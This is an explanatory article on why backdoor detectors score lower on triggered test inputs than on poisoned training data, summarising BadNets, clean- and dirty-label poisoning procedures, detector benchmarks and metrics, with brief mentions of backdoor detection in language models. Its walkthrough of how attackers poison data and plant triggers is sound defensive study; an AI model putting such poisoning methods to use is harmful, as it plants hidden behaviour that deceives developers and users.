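# Why backdoor detectors score lower on triggered test inputs than on poisoned training samples

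## How does checking training data differ from checking inputs to a finished model?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an output that the attacker chose in advance. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) demonstrated the attack on image classifiers. One model classified a stop sign with a sticker on it as a speed-limit sign, while its accuracy on unaltered signs fell by less than 1%.

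A developer who tests a backdoored model on ordinary data will find nothing wrong. Researchers have therefore built detectors that examine samples one by one for signs of a trigger. A defender can run a detector on the training data, where the attacker left altered examples, or on the inputs that reach the finished model. The same detector often scores lower on the inputs. *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports this drop for all of the several detectors it compares, with little explanation of the cause.

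### A dirty-label attack from start to finish

Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, spread evenly over ten classes such as airplane, bird, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

Suppose an attacker wants a model trained on these images to output "bird" whenever the attacker chooses. The attacker can add altered images to the training set, which is plausible when a developer gathers data from untrusted sources, but has no access to the training process. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Tsipras, Turner and Mądry, 2019) describes the standard procedure. The attacker picks some images at random, stamps a trigger on each (typically a black-and-white pattern three pixels square, in a corner) and changes each label to "bird". Each altered image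 is a training poison, and "bird" is the target class.

The poisoning rate is the number of poisons divided by the size of the whole training set. At the 5% rate Huang and colleagues used, 2,500 images are poisons. If the attacker takes them all from the other nine classes, 7,500 images are now labeled "bird", and a third of those actually show trucks, frogs and other non-birds, with a pattern in the corner. Because the poisons are mislabeled, this is a dirty-label attack.

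The developer then trains a model by adjusting its weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives a low probability to the label attached to an image. For clean images, the model can reduce the loss by learning what birds and trucks look like. When a poison shows a truck labeled "bird", learning what trucks look like doesn't help the model predict that label. The pattern in the corner is the one thing that all such images share, so the model learns to treat it as a sign of the target class. This takes far fewer than 2,500 poisons. Tsipras and colleagues found the attack very effective with about 75, or 0.15% of the training set.

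Once the model is in use, the attacker takes a new photograph of a truck, stamps the same pattern on it and submits it. This is a triggered test input: it carries the trigger, but it was not in the training set. If the attack has worked, the model answers "bird". The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Tsipras and colleagues write it as

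Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where x is a test image, y its true class, T the operation that adds the trigger, f the model and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t leaves out real birds, which the model should call birds anyway. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, omit that condition from their formula. On CIFAR-10 an accurate model with no backdoor at all would then already score about 10%.

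Huang and colleagues measured a 100% success rate for the BadNets attack on a ResNet-18, a widely used image network, at 5% poisoning. The model still classified 87.6% of clean test images correctly. A developer would notice little change in accuracy. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) report that a model without a backdoor reached 93.9% accuracy on the same dataset, while a model trained with 1,000 poisoned images, each carrying a small white square, reached 93.2%. The attack on the second model succeeded 94% of the time.

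### How a clean-label attack differs

Wrong labels make poisoned samples easier to detect, since anyone who looks at them will see trucks labeled "bird". Tsipras and colleagues tried a crude check based on this. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to compute the loss on every image in a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were poisoned. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with an average of fewer than one in a random draw of 300.

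In a clean-label attack, every poisoned sample is correctly labelled as the target class. If that class is birds, stamping the trigger on otherwise unaltered pictures of birds works badly, because the model can already recognise the bird and so learns little from the trigger. Even when Tsipras and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the target class this way, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes.

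They fixed this by making the birds harder for a model to recognise. Before adding the trigger, they changed the pixels slightly to increase the loss of a separate, already trained model as much as possible while the picture still looked like a bird to a person. This made the trigger the easier cue. With 75 such poisons, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. In a related test, they removed the trigger from the poisons, and the loss on them stayed high throughout training, which is good evidence that the model was relying on the trigger and not on the bird.

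*A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019) presents an attack, later called SIG, that lays a faint signal such as a sine wave over the whole picture instead of using such noise. This simple attack needs many poisoned images. On handwritten digits, its success fell rapidly once the attacker poisoned less than 20% of the target class. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), also describes clean-label attacks as typically needing more poisoned samples. However, *Narcissus* (2022) presents a clean-label attack that needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set, which would be 25 images in a set the size of CIFAR-10.

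The poisoning rate also has an upper limit. When Tsipras and colleagues poisoned every image in the target class, the model relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the whole class without it. A 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 is below that limit but still high for a clean-label attack, since all 2,500 poisons must come from the 5,000 images of one class.

Poisoned training samples also resemble triggered test inputs more closely in dirty-label attacks than in clean-label attacks. In a dirty-label attack, both might be pictures of trucks with the trigger. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned sample might be a bird with the trigger, while the test input is a truck with the trigger, because the attacker wants the model to classify the truck as a bird.

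### What the defender has to work with

Huang and colleagues assume a defender who controls the training process but does not know the trigger, the target class, the poisoning rate or which samples are poisoned. When cleaning the training set, this defender still has a label for every image, although some labels are false. All 50,000 images are available at once, so a detector can compare each image with the others that share its label. For a poisoned image, these include the other poisoned images. The defender can also record how the loss on each image changes during training.

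A defender checking training data also has a model trained on exactly those images. Most of the detectors that Huang and colleagues compared need a model that has already been trained on the suspect data, including the poisoned samples, and score each sample by how that model handles it. The defender can then discard the suspicious images and train again.

At test time, the model's defender may be someone other than the person who trained it, such as a company that downloaded the finished model. In the situation that Li and colleagues describe, a single image arrives, the model assigns it to a class, and the detector must decide whether to trust that prediction. The defender has no true label for the image, no training set for comparison and no record of the training, but may have a small clean set of samples known to be free of triggers. Li and colleagues assume 100 clean images per class,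 together with an estimate of the trigger from an earlier inspection of the model. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, also treat a small clean set as the normal case. Mistakes are also more serious at test time, because a false alarm denies a legitimate user an answer, whereas a false alarm in the training set loses one image out of 50,000.

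When a detector needed a label at test time, Huang and colleagues gave it the model's prediction instead. If the attack works, the model predicts the target class for a triggered test input, which is the same label a poisoned training sample carries. The predictions are less reliable for clean inputs, since a model with 87.6% accuracy mislabels about one clean test image in eight. Huang and colleagues saw no obvious substitute for the training record, and they left the one detector that depends on it out of their test-time comparison.

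In principle, having more material to examine can only help a defender. Pichler and colleagues argue this for a related question, whether a model has a backdoor at all. A defender who has the training data can train the model from it, and so can do anything that a defender with only the model can do. But this argument applies to the best possible detector. A real detector may ignore most of the available material, and it would work just as well without the material it ignores.

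How much a detector uses depends largely on its family:

- **Feature-statistics detectors**, such as activation clustering and spectral signatures, compare a sample's internal activations (the numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer) with those of other samples in its class.
- **Per-input detectors**, such as STRIP and Huang and colleagues' own Cognitive Distillation, change one input and watch the model's response.
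- **Training-history detectors**, such as the first stage of Anti-Backdoor Learning, use how a sample's loss developed during training, since the model tends to fit poisons sooner than clean images.

A method can also have a version for each task. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, lists two versions of STRIP. Both use the model and some clean data, and the version for training sets also uses the poisoned dataset.

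### How to score a detector

A detector gives each sample a suspicion score, and the defender flags every sample above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples that the defender flags. Here, "poisoned" covers both training poisons and triggered test inputs. The false positive rate is the share of clean samples that the defender flags. Precision is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

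In this example, a detector ranks ten samples, two poisoned and eight clean, and places the poisoned ones first and fourth. The table shows what happens as the defender moves down the list, from the most suspicious sample to the least.

| Samples flagged | Last one added | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | poisoned | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | clean | 50% | 12.5% | 50% |
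| 3 | clean | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| 4 | poisoned | 100% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | clean | 100% | 37.5% | 40% |
| 10 | clean | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Each threshold gives a different result, so researchers prefer a measure that covers all thresholds. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the chance that the detector ranks a random poisoned sample as more suspicious than a random clean one. For example, if a detector ranks two poisoned and eight clean samples from most to least suspicious, and the poisoned ones come first and fourth, then the first ranks above all eight clean samples and the fourth above six. The detector therefore orders 14 of the 16 pairs of poisoned and clean samples correctly, an AUROC of 87.5%. The AUROC also equals the area under a plot of the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

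If the list is reversed, the poisoned samples come seventh and tenth. Only two of the 16 pairs of one poisoned and one clean sample are then in the right order, so the AUROC is 12.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. An AUROC of 10% means that the clean sample gets the higher suspicion score in nine out of ten pairs, not that the detector catches a tenth of the poisoned samples. A defender who removes the top of such a list throws away clean samples and keeps the poisoned ones. Reading the list from the bottom would give an AUROC of 90%, but a defender who has no known poisoned samples to test with cannot tell that the order is reversed.

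AUROCs far below 50% occur in practice, including on training data. Huang and colleagues tested the spectral signatures detector against one attack on CIFAR-10. Its training-set AUROC was 6.7% with a VGG-16, an older network design, and 98.7% with a ResNet-18.

AUROC can make a detector look better than it is when poisoned samples are rare. For such cases, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend plotting precision against the true positive rate (also called recall). The area under that curve is the AUPRC. A common way to compute it is to average the precision at each poisoned sample. In the table those values are 100% and 50%, so the AUPRC is 75%. Random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of poisoned samples, which is 20% in the table and 5% in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

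In a realistic training set of 50,000 images, 2,500 of them poisoned, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 2,250 poisoned images and 2,375 clean ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. For STRIP against BadNets on a VGG-16, Huang and colleagues report a training-set AUROC of 94.8% but an AUPRC of only 37.1%.

AUPRC changes with the share of poisoned samples, so its values are comparable only between sets with the same share. AUROC can be compared across sets with different shares, as long as the share does not change the suspicion scores themselves. Huang and colleagues use AUROC as their main measure, so the training-test gap is the detector's AUROC on training poisons minus its AUROC on triggered test inputs, in percentage points.

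## How large is the measured drop?

The average drop is small for most detectors. Huang and colleagues scored six detectors on both poisoned training samples and triggered test inputs, and four of them lost less than three points of AUROC. The other two, activation clustering and spectral signatures, lost about 9 and 14 points. These figures date from 2023, and few researchers have since tested detectors on both kinds of data.

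### The 2023 benchmark

The benchmark covers twelve attacks with very different triggers. BadNets and Trojan put a small patch on the image, Blend mixes in a faint picture of Hello Kitty, and SIG adds a periodic signal. DFST, Nashville (an Instagram filter) and Smooth restyle the whole image, while WaNet warps it. Dynamic and ISSBA generate a different trigger for each image. FC uses optimised noise, and CL combines optimised noise with a patch.

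Huang and colleagues ran eleven of these attacks on CIFAR-10. They also ran BadNets on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and BadNets and ISSBA on 200 classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. For each of these fourteen combinations of dataset and attack, they trained five network architectures on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, which have small images, and two on ImageNet. This produced 64 backdoored models across six different architectures. CIFAR-10 accounts for 55 of them, so the averages mostly reflect results on small photographs.

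The researchers trained each model on a dataset with 5% poisoned samples, then ran the detectors on that dataset and on a test set in which 5% of the images carried the trigger (500 of 10,000 on CIFAR-10). The model and the share of poisoned samples are therefore the same for both sets, so AUPRC is as comparable between them as AUROC.

Unlike the other detectors, Frequency is a separate classifier that looks for traces of a trigger in an image's frequency spectrum, without using the backdoored model. Huang and colleagues trained it on traffic signs with artificial triggers and left it out of the GTSRB and ImageNet tests. Their own method, Cognitive Distillation, searches for the smallest part of an image that still produces the same model output, and treats the image as suspicious if that part is very small. One version compares the model's logits (raw class scores), and the other compares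 its features (the activations of a deep layer).

The table gives the average scores in percent. The gaps come from the unrounded AUROC figures.

| Detector | AUROC, training | AUROC, test | Gap | AUPRC, training | AUPRC, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 63.8 | 49.6 | 14.2 | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Activation clustering | 82.6 | 73.2 | 9.4 | 52.0 | 38.2 |
| STRIP | 78.6 | 76.0 | 2.6 | 32.9 | 28.4 |
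| Frequency | 84.6 | 82.5 | 2.1 | – | – |
| Cognitive Distillation, logits | 96.5 | 94.9 | 1.6 | 76.8 | 71.7 |
| Cognitive Distillation, features | 92.7 | 91.7 | 0.9 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | 83.6 | – | – | 36.4 | – |

Spectral signatures is a weak detector of poisoned training samples, and on triggered test inputs it does no better than guessing on average. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which needs the training record, has no score for test inputs.

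The detectors rank in nearly the same order on training data and test inputs, with one exception. Activation clustering beats STRIP by four AUROC points on training data but trails it by almost three on test inputs. A defender who chose between them by training-set AUROC would therefore pick the one with the lower AUROC on test inputs. By AUPRC, activation clustering scores higher than STRIP on both.

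AUPRC falls by more points than AUROC for every detector scored on both. The logits version of Cognitive Distillation loses 5.1 points of AUPRC and 1.6 of AUROC, and spectral signatures loses more than half of its AUPRC. AUPRC depends heavily on the samples at the top of the detector's ranking, so a modest loss of AUROC can mean noticeably more false alarms among the samples a defender would examine first. However, the two measures weight the experiments differently, because the AUROC averages count each of the fourteen combinations once and the AUPRC averages count each of the 64 models once.

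All these figures are for a 5% poisoning rate. Huang and colleagues also tried rates from 1% to 10% on CIFAR-10. They found activation clustering, spectral signatures and Anti-Backdoor Learning quite sensitive to the rate, and describe the test-set results as similar. The gaps in the table could be larger or smaller at other rates, particularly for the two feature-statistics detectors.

### Which attacks cause the drop?

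In the published scores for the logits version of Cognitive Distillation, two attacks, CL and SIG, account for 89% of the net drop from training to test AUROC. The drop totals 21.8 points across the fourteen combinations. CL contributes 13.4 points, as the detector's score falls from 98.8% to 85.3%, and SIG contributes 6.0, with a fall from 96.9% to 90.9%. The other twelve combinations lose 0.2 points on average.

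CL and SIG are both clean-label attacks. CL makes the target-class images harder to recognise. It comes from Turner, Tsipras and Mądry's *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (2018), an early version of *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*. SIG is Barni and colleagues' sine-wave attack.

The drop for the features version of Cognitive Distillation depends even more on a single attack. This version loses 13.2 points on CL, more than its net loss of 12.9 points over all fourteen combinations. Across the other thirteen, its test scores are on average very slightly higher than its training scores.

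About two thirds of STRIP's total drop comes from a different attack, SIG, on which its AUROC falls from 81.7% to 57.4%. On CL it falls only 1.2 points, so being clean-label is evidently not enough to make an attack harder for every detector at test time.

The next table shows how much CL and SIG affect each detector's scores, and where the test score is higher than the training score. Attacks are on CIFAR-10 unless the table lists another dataset.

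| Detector | Share of net drop from CL and SIG | Average drop on the other combinations | Test score higher for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 4% | 16.6 | FC; BadNets on GTSRB; ISSBA on ImageNet |
| Activation clustering | 54% | 5.1 | DFST; FC; Trojan; BadNets on ImageNet |
| STRIP | 69% | 1.0 | DFST; Trojan; BadNets on GTSRB |
| Frequency | 59% | 1.1 | WaNet |
| Cognitive Distillation, logits | 89% | 0.2 | BadNets; DFST; WaNet |
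| Cognitive Distillation, features | 124% | −0.3 | BadNets; Blend; DFST; FC; Trojan; WaNet; BadNets on GTSRB |

A share above 100% means the other combinations show a net rise. The test score is higher in 21 of the 81 comparisons. Huang and colleagues' statement that all detectors do worse at test time is true of the averages but not of every attack.

Many of these rises are too small to mean much. For a single model tested on 500 triggered images and 9,500 clean ones, an AUROC near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 points, by a standard approximation. Averaging over five models reduces that somewhat, but a rise or drop of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence of a real difference. The largest rise, for spectral signatures against ISSBA, is 14.1 points, from 42.2% to 56.3%, and neither score would be much use to a defender.

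For the two feature-statistics detectors, the drop is real and much more widespread. Activation clustering's largest drop is against CL, where its AUROC falls from 70.1% to 25.7%, well below chance. Its AUROC also falls by 25 points against BadNets on GTSRB, 20 against ISSBA, 13 against Nashville and 10 against Blend.

Spectral signatures scores 11 to 20 points lower on triggered test inputs than on poisoned training samples for eight of the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks. Its largest drop, from 99.7% to 9.2%, is against BadNets on ImageNet. That combination accounts for 44% of the method's total drop but is based on only two models. Weighting every model equally reduces the average drop from about 14 points to between 12 and 13.

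Even for a single attack, the average score can be a poor guide to what a defender with one particular network should expect. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, the average score of spectral signatures over five architectures drops from 62.9% to 45.5%. The ResNet-18 accounts for all of that drop, with its score falling from 99.5% to 10.7%. On the other four, the score changes by less than seven points, and on two of them it rises.

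### A second measurement on both sides

Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) provide another comparison in *IBD-PSC*, although they did not set out to measure the gap. They designed their detector to filter inputs to a finished model and then also tried it on training sets.

The detector, also called IBD-PSC, distorts the model instead of the image. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which standardise their inputs and then rescale and shift the results by learned amounts. The defender multiplies those learned amounts by 1.5, starting with the last layer and working backwards. As more layers are changed, the model's confidence in its predictions falls for clean images, but its confidence in the target class hardly changes for images with the trigger.

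To decide how many layers to change, the defender uses 100 clean images and stops at the point where the altered model misclassifies more than 60% of them. This gives the first altered model. Four more follow, each with one more layer changed. The suspicion score of an image x is

s(x) = (1/5) · [p₁(y′ | x) + … + p₅(y′ | x)],

where y′ is the label that the original model predicts and pᵢ(y′ | x) is the probability that altered model i gives to that label. The defender flags the image if the score exceeds 0.9. The method needs no true label, so the defender can apply it to a training image in exactly the same way as to a new one.

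Hou and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate. They report training-set figures for BadNets, WaNet and BATT, whose trigger is a spatial transformation of the image. The table compares these figures with their separate test-time results, as AUROC in percent.

| Attack | Training | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| WaNet | 99.8 | 98.4 | 1.4 |
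| BATT | 99.4 | 99.9 | −0.5 |

The average gap is 0.3 points. This fits the earlier benchmark, in which detectors that examine one input at a time lost little on most attacks. But it is a weak test, because all the scores are so close to 100% that a large difference in difficulty between the two tasks could go unnoticed. The training-set comparison also omits clean-label attacks, which caused most of the drop for Cognitive Distillation and STRIP.

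In the same training-set test, Hou and colleagues ran Cognitive Distillation and MSPC, a detector designed for cleaning training data. Cognitive Distillation scored 98.0% against BadNets, 71.0% against WaNet and 76.7% against BATT. MSPC scored 98.0%, 74.7% and 98.6% against the same attacks. They give no test-time figures for either detector, so the gap between training-set and test-time scores can't be calculated from these results.

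It is unsafe to compare a training figure from one study with a test figure from another, because results can vary widely between studies. Huang and colleagues, using the same architecture and also measuring on training data, got 95.7% for the logits version of Cognitive Distillation against WaNet and 85.0% for the features version. The two studies' results differ by at least 14 points, far more than the detector's average training-test gap.

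The mismatch is worse for STRIP. Huang and colleagues tested it against WaNet on a ResNet-18 and report an AUROC of 80.5% on the training set and 83.6% on the test set, a rise of about three points. Hou and colleagues report a test AUROC of 46.9%, which is more than 33 points below Huang and colleagues' training score. But the two studies used different poisoning rates and different versions of WaNet. Huang and colleagues strengthened WaNet's distortion and left the training process alone, whereas Hou and colleagues class WaNet as an attack that also controls the training process.

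### What studies have measured since

Few studies score the same detector on both poisoned training samples and triggered test inputs, and none since 2023 appears to have repeated the comparison across a similar range of detectors and attacks. Researchers tend to treat the two tasks as separate fields. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), for example, divides data-filtering defences into those for training data and those for test data.

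Newer detectors that screen training data have produced much stronger results than the older detectors. *SCR* (2026) reports a detector that finds at least 98% of the poisoned training samples in every setting tested, with an average false positive rate below 2% on each of three datasets. The detector removed nothing from the same datasets when they contained no poisons. *GradSentry* (2026) presents a filter for the data used to fine-tune language models. The filter computes a gradient for each training sample (the direction in which that sample would push the model's weights) and checks it for an unusual pattern. This method needs access to the training data, so someone who has only the finished model cannot use it.

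The older feature-statistics detectors can fail on training data as well. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning, activation clustering caught no poisons and spectral signatures had an AUROC of 54.5%. The paper does not explain the spectral result. A detector that scores near chance on training data has little room to drop at test time, so a small drop is a good sign only if the training score is high.

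Other studies start with a trained model. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) changes the foreground and background of an image and checks whether the model still finds the same objects. *DetectViT* (2026) covers vision transformers, a newer type of image network not included in the 2023 benchmark, and poisons 5% of the test data by default. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far a model's behaviour on a new input can be traced to trusted data, and reports AUROCs of at least 98% for several types of backdoor in language models.

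The drop is also harder to measure in language models when the triggered test inputs come from different datasets than the poisoned training samples, a problem the CIFAR-10 experiments avoid. *UniGuardian* (2025) poisoned 5% of Alpaca, a collection of 52,000 instructions with answers, and fine-tuned language models on it. It then tested detection on triggered inputs from three other datasets, including a collection of text messages. This test is realistic because users will type things that look nothing like the training data. But comparing the results with scores on the Alpaca poisons would mix the effect of unseen inputs with the effect of a different kind of text.

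The usual measures of success are another obstacle. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found no standard set of metrics. The most common is the attack success rate, which about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences report. Wu and colleagues likewise judge defences in their main results by the attack success rate and accuracy that remain afterwards. One of their summary scores is

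DER = [max(0, ΔASR) − max(0, ΔACC) + 1] / 2,

where ΔASR is the fall in attack success rate and ΔACC the fall in clean accuracy that the defence causes. This is a sensible way to judge a complete defence, but it can't be converted into an AUROC, and for detectors it has different meanings on the two sides.

Suppose a detector catches 97% of poisoned samples. In a training set with 2,500 poisons it misses 75, about as many as a very effective dirty-label attack needed in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, so the retrained model could still have a working backdoor. At test time, the same detection rate would stop 97 of every 100 triggered inputs. Comparing attack success rates could therefore make a detector seem better at test time even if it recognised triggers equally well in both settings, or somewhat worse at test time.

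When Wu and colleagues measured complete defences this way, they found activation clustering and spectral signatures "quite ineffective" on all four of their datasets and advised against using them further. The detectors with the largest gaps in the 2023 benchmark are therefore ones that a defender would have little reason to choose today.

The choice of attacks matters at least as much. Abad and colleagues found that researchers most often use poisoning rates of 1% and 5%, and that more than 73% of defences are tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10. The 2023 benchmark is typical in these respects. But most evaluations use dirty-label attacks and largely overlook clean-label ones, even though SIG, a clean-label attack, is among the five most commonly tested. Someone who scored Cognitive Distillation on both training samples and test inputs using only dirty-label attacks would probably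 conclude that it has no training-test gap.

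## Why do detectors based on internal features lose the most?

Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare a sample with the rest of its class, so its score can change when the other samples change, even if its own features stay the same. In the benchmark of Huang and colleagues, more than half of these detectors' average drop on CIFAR-10 comes from ranking clean images as more suspicious than triggered ones. The rest comes from weaker separation between the two.

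### How spectral signatures scores a sample

A class that contains dirty-label poisons is a mixture of two populations, such as real birds and trucks with a trigger. Their pixels overlap too much for simple statistics to tell them apart. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that the network's later layers pull them apart, because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label and training therefore amplifies it. Their detector works as follows:

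1. Train the network on the suspect data and compute a feature vector R(x), the activations of a late layer, for every image x.
2. Take the n images that share a label and subtract their mean, R̂ = (1/n) · [R(x₁) + … + R(xₙ)], from each vector.
3. Find v, the direction of unit length along which the centred vectors vary most. In matrix terms, v is the top right singular vector of the matrix whose rows are the centred vectors.
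4. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)², its squared distance from the mean along v.
5. Remove the highest-scoring images from each class and train again.

When Tran and colleagues added backdoored images of planes to the bird class in one test, most of the extra variation lay in a single direction, v. The largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, rose from 1,194 to 1,613, while the next largest rose only from 1,116 to 1,207.

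They also prove when the method must work. Let e be the poisons' share of the class, and suppose neither population has a variance above σ² in any direction. If e is below one half, the score separates the two populations almost completely whenever

(distance between the two means)² ≥ 6σ²/e.

The method is guaranteed to work when the mean features of clean and poisoned samples are about 11σ apart if 5% of the samples are poisoned, or about 4σ apart if one third are. Tran and colleagues did not try to optimize the constants, so the method can also succeed at shorter distances.

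The method fails even on training data if the features of poisoned and clean images are too similar. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on sets of 800 images with 100 poisons each. The detector flagged 135 images per set but caught no poisons for most pairs of classes, because the poisons' features barely differed from those of the clean target images.

*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the method to models of program code, still groups training samples by label and computes a separate mean for each group.

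### How activation clustering scores a sample

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar idea. The network gives a bird and a triggered truck the same label for different reasons, so their activations should differ. The defender records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, groups them by label and reduces each vector to about ten numbers with independent component analysis. The k-means algorithm then splits each class into two clusters by placing two centres and assigning every image to the nearer one.

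K-means always returns two clusters, whether or not the class contains poisons. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to decide. The most reliable in their tests is to retrain without a cluster and see how the new model classifies it. A cheaper one is to compare sizes, since clean classes tend to split roughly in half. The third is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters describe the data. For a single sample i, the standard formula is

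sᵢ = (bᵢ − aᵢ) / max(aᵢ, bᵢ),

where aᵢ is the sample's mean distance to the rest of its own cluster and bᵢ its mean distance to the other cluster. A value near 1 means that the sample clearly belongs where k-means put it, and a value near 0 means that it lies between the two.

Chen and colleagues found average silhouette scores of at most 0.11 in clean classes and usually 0.15 or more in poisoned ones. One exception was a class of traffic signs with 30% poisons, which scored 0.09, the same as it did without poisons. This 30% share is close to the one-third share in Huang and colleagues' dirty-label experiments on CIFAR-10.

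Huang and colleagues rank the samples by silhouette score. An AUROC needs one score per sample, so they presumably use the individual sᵢ. The formula is the same for poisoned and clean samples. The average bᵢ is also the same for both clusters, because it covers the same set of distances between them, so the tighter cluster, with the smaller aᵢ, tends to rank higher. The detector therefore works if the poisons lie closer together than the clean images do, and its ranking can reverse if triggered test inputs are more scattered than clean ones.

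*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) applied activation clustering to validation images instead of training images. Silhouette scores for sets with and without triggered images overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher. This is only indirect evidence about the training-test gap, because nobody had poisoned these models. Their triggers exploited weaknesses that arose in ordinary training, and nothing in that training pushed the networks to learn a separate representation of the triggers.

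### Predictions in place of labels

Huang and colleagues expected that using predictions instead of labels at test time would matter little when the predictions are accurate and would degrade detection otherwise. Chen and colleagues' pseudocode for activation clustering already groups training images by prediction, although their text says label. The two groupings should be similar on training data, since the network is trained to reproduce the labels.

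They differ more on test data. The CIFAR-10 models in the benchmark put 7% to 16% of clean test images in the wrong class. That is about 670 to 1,520 of the 9,500 clean images in the test set, compared with only 500 triggered images.

The misplaced images are spread over ten classes, roughly 70 to 150 in each, so most fall outside the target class. Nearly all the triggered images are in the target class, so they still form a large group there. The misplaced images are more likely to hurt detection in the other nine classes, where they are a minority among correctly placed images. Spectral signatures can give that minority high scores, and k-means can separate it from the rest of the class.

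If this were the main cause of the drop, the least accurate networks should lose the most. The table shows each network's published AUROCs, in percent, averaged over the eleven CIFAR-10 attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Spectral signatures, training | Spectral signatures, test | Activation clustering, training | Activation clustering, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 85.1 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 75.6 | 69.4 |
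| ResNet-18 | 87.6 | 92.3 | 59.5 | 95.4 | 87.7 |
| VGG-16 | 88.8 | 34.8 | 31.7 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| PreAct-ResNet-101 | 89.2 | 68.5 | 48.0 | 69.7 | 52.4 |
| GoogLeNet | 92.7 | 63.6 | 54.6 | 94.0 | 80.7 |

Detectors based on internal features do not lose the most. MobileNetV2 misplaces twice as many clean images as GoogLeNet, yet activation clustering loses only 6 points on MobileNetV2 and 13 on GoogLeNet. With MobileNetV2, spectral signatures scores higher on test data than on training data.

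Results on the other datasets support the same conclusion. On traffic signs, the networks are 97% to 99% accurate, yet activation clustering still loses 25 points. Against BadNets on ImageNet, where the two networks classify only 58% and 66% of clean images correctly, its score rises from 95.8% to 100%.

These comparisons suggest that wrong predictions are unlikely to be the main cause, but they don't show that wrong predictions have no effect, because the networks differ in more than accuracy. The direct test would be to score the same test images again with correct labels for the clean ones. Huang and colleagues don't report doing this.

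A CIFAR-10 test class also has about a fifth as many images as a training class, which makes the estimate of v noisier. The basic form of Tran and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the defender knows the mean and the top direction exactly.

### When poisons outnumber clean images in a class

Both detectors look for a minority, and a low poisoning rate does not guarantee that the poisons are one. Suppose the clean images of the target class cluster around one point in feature space and the poisons around another, a distance D away. The class mean lies on the line between them, closer to the larger cluster. If e is the poisons' share, then

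- the poisons lie (1 − e)D from the mean, and
- the clean images lie eD from the mean.

When v points along this line, spectral signatures gives the poisons a score of about (1 − e)²D² and the clean images about e²D². When a third of the images are poisoned, the poisons score four times as high. At one half the scores are equal, and above one half the clean images look like the outliers. Tran and colleagues' guarantee therefore stops at one half. Chen and colleagues also assume that poisons are the minority when they treat the smaller cluster as poisoned.

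The poisoned share of the target class depends heavily on the number of classes. At a 5% poisoning rate, dirty-label poisons make up a third of the target class on CIFAR-10. On the 200-class ImageNet subset, the same rate gives the target class 5,000 poisons and 500 clean images, so 91% of it is poisoned. A clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at that rate poisons half of the target class.

The best evidence that this matters comes from training data. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Gradient Based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks*, tested older detectors on CIFAR-10 with 10% poisoning. At that rate, dirty-label poisons aimed at a single target class make up about half of it. In this setting, activation clustering caught none of the poisons from BadNets, Blend, ISSBA or LF (which uses a low-frequency noise trigger). When the same attacks spread their poisons over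 five target classes, it caught between 80% and 99.7%. If the overall rate was unchanged, each target class was then about one-sixth poisoned. Yuan and colleagues also suspect that the high poisoning rate caused the failures.

However, activation clustering can miss many poisons even when their share is low. In two further attacks, which targeted every class and poisoned about a tenth of each, it caught 29% and 50% of the poisons.

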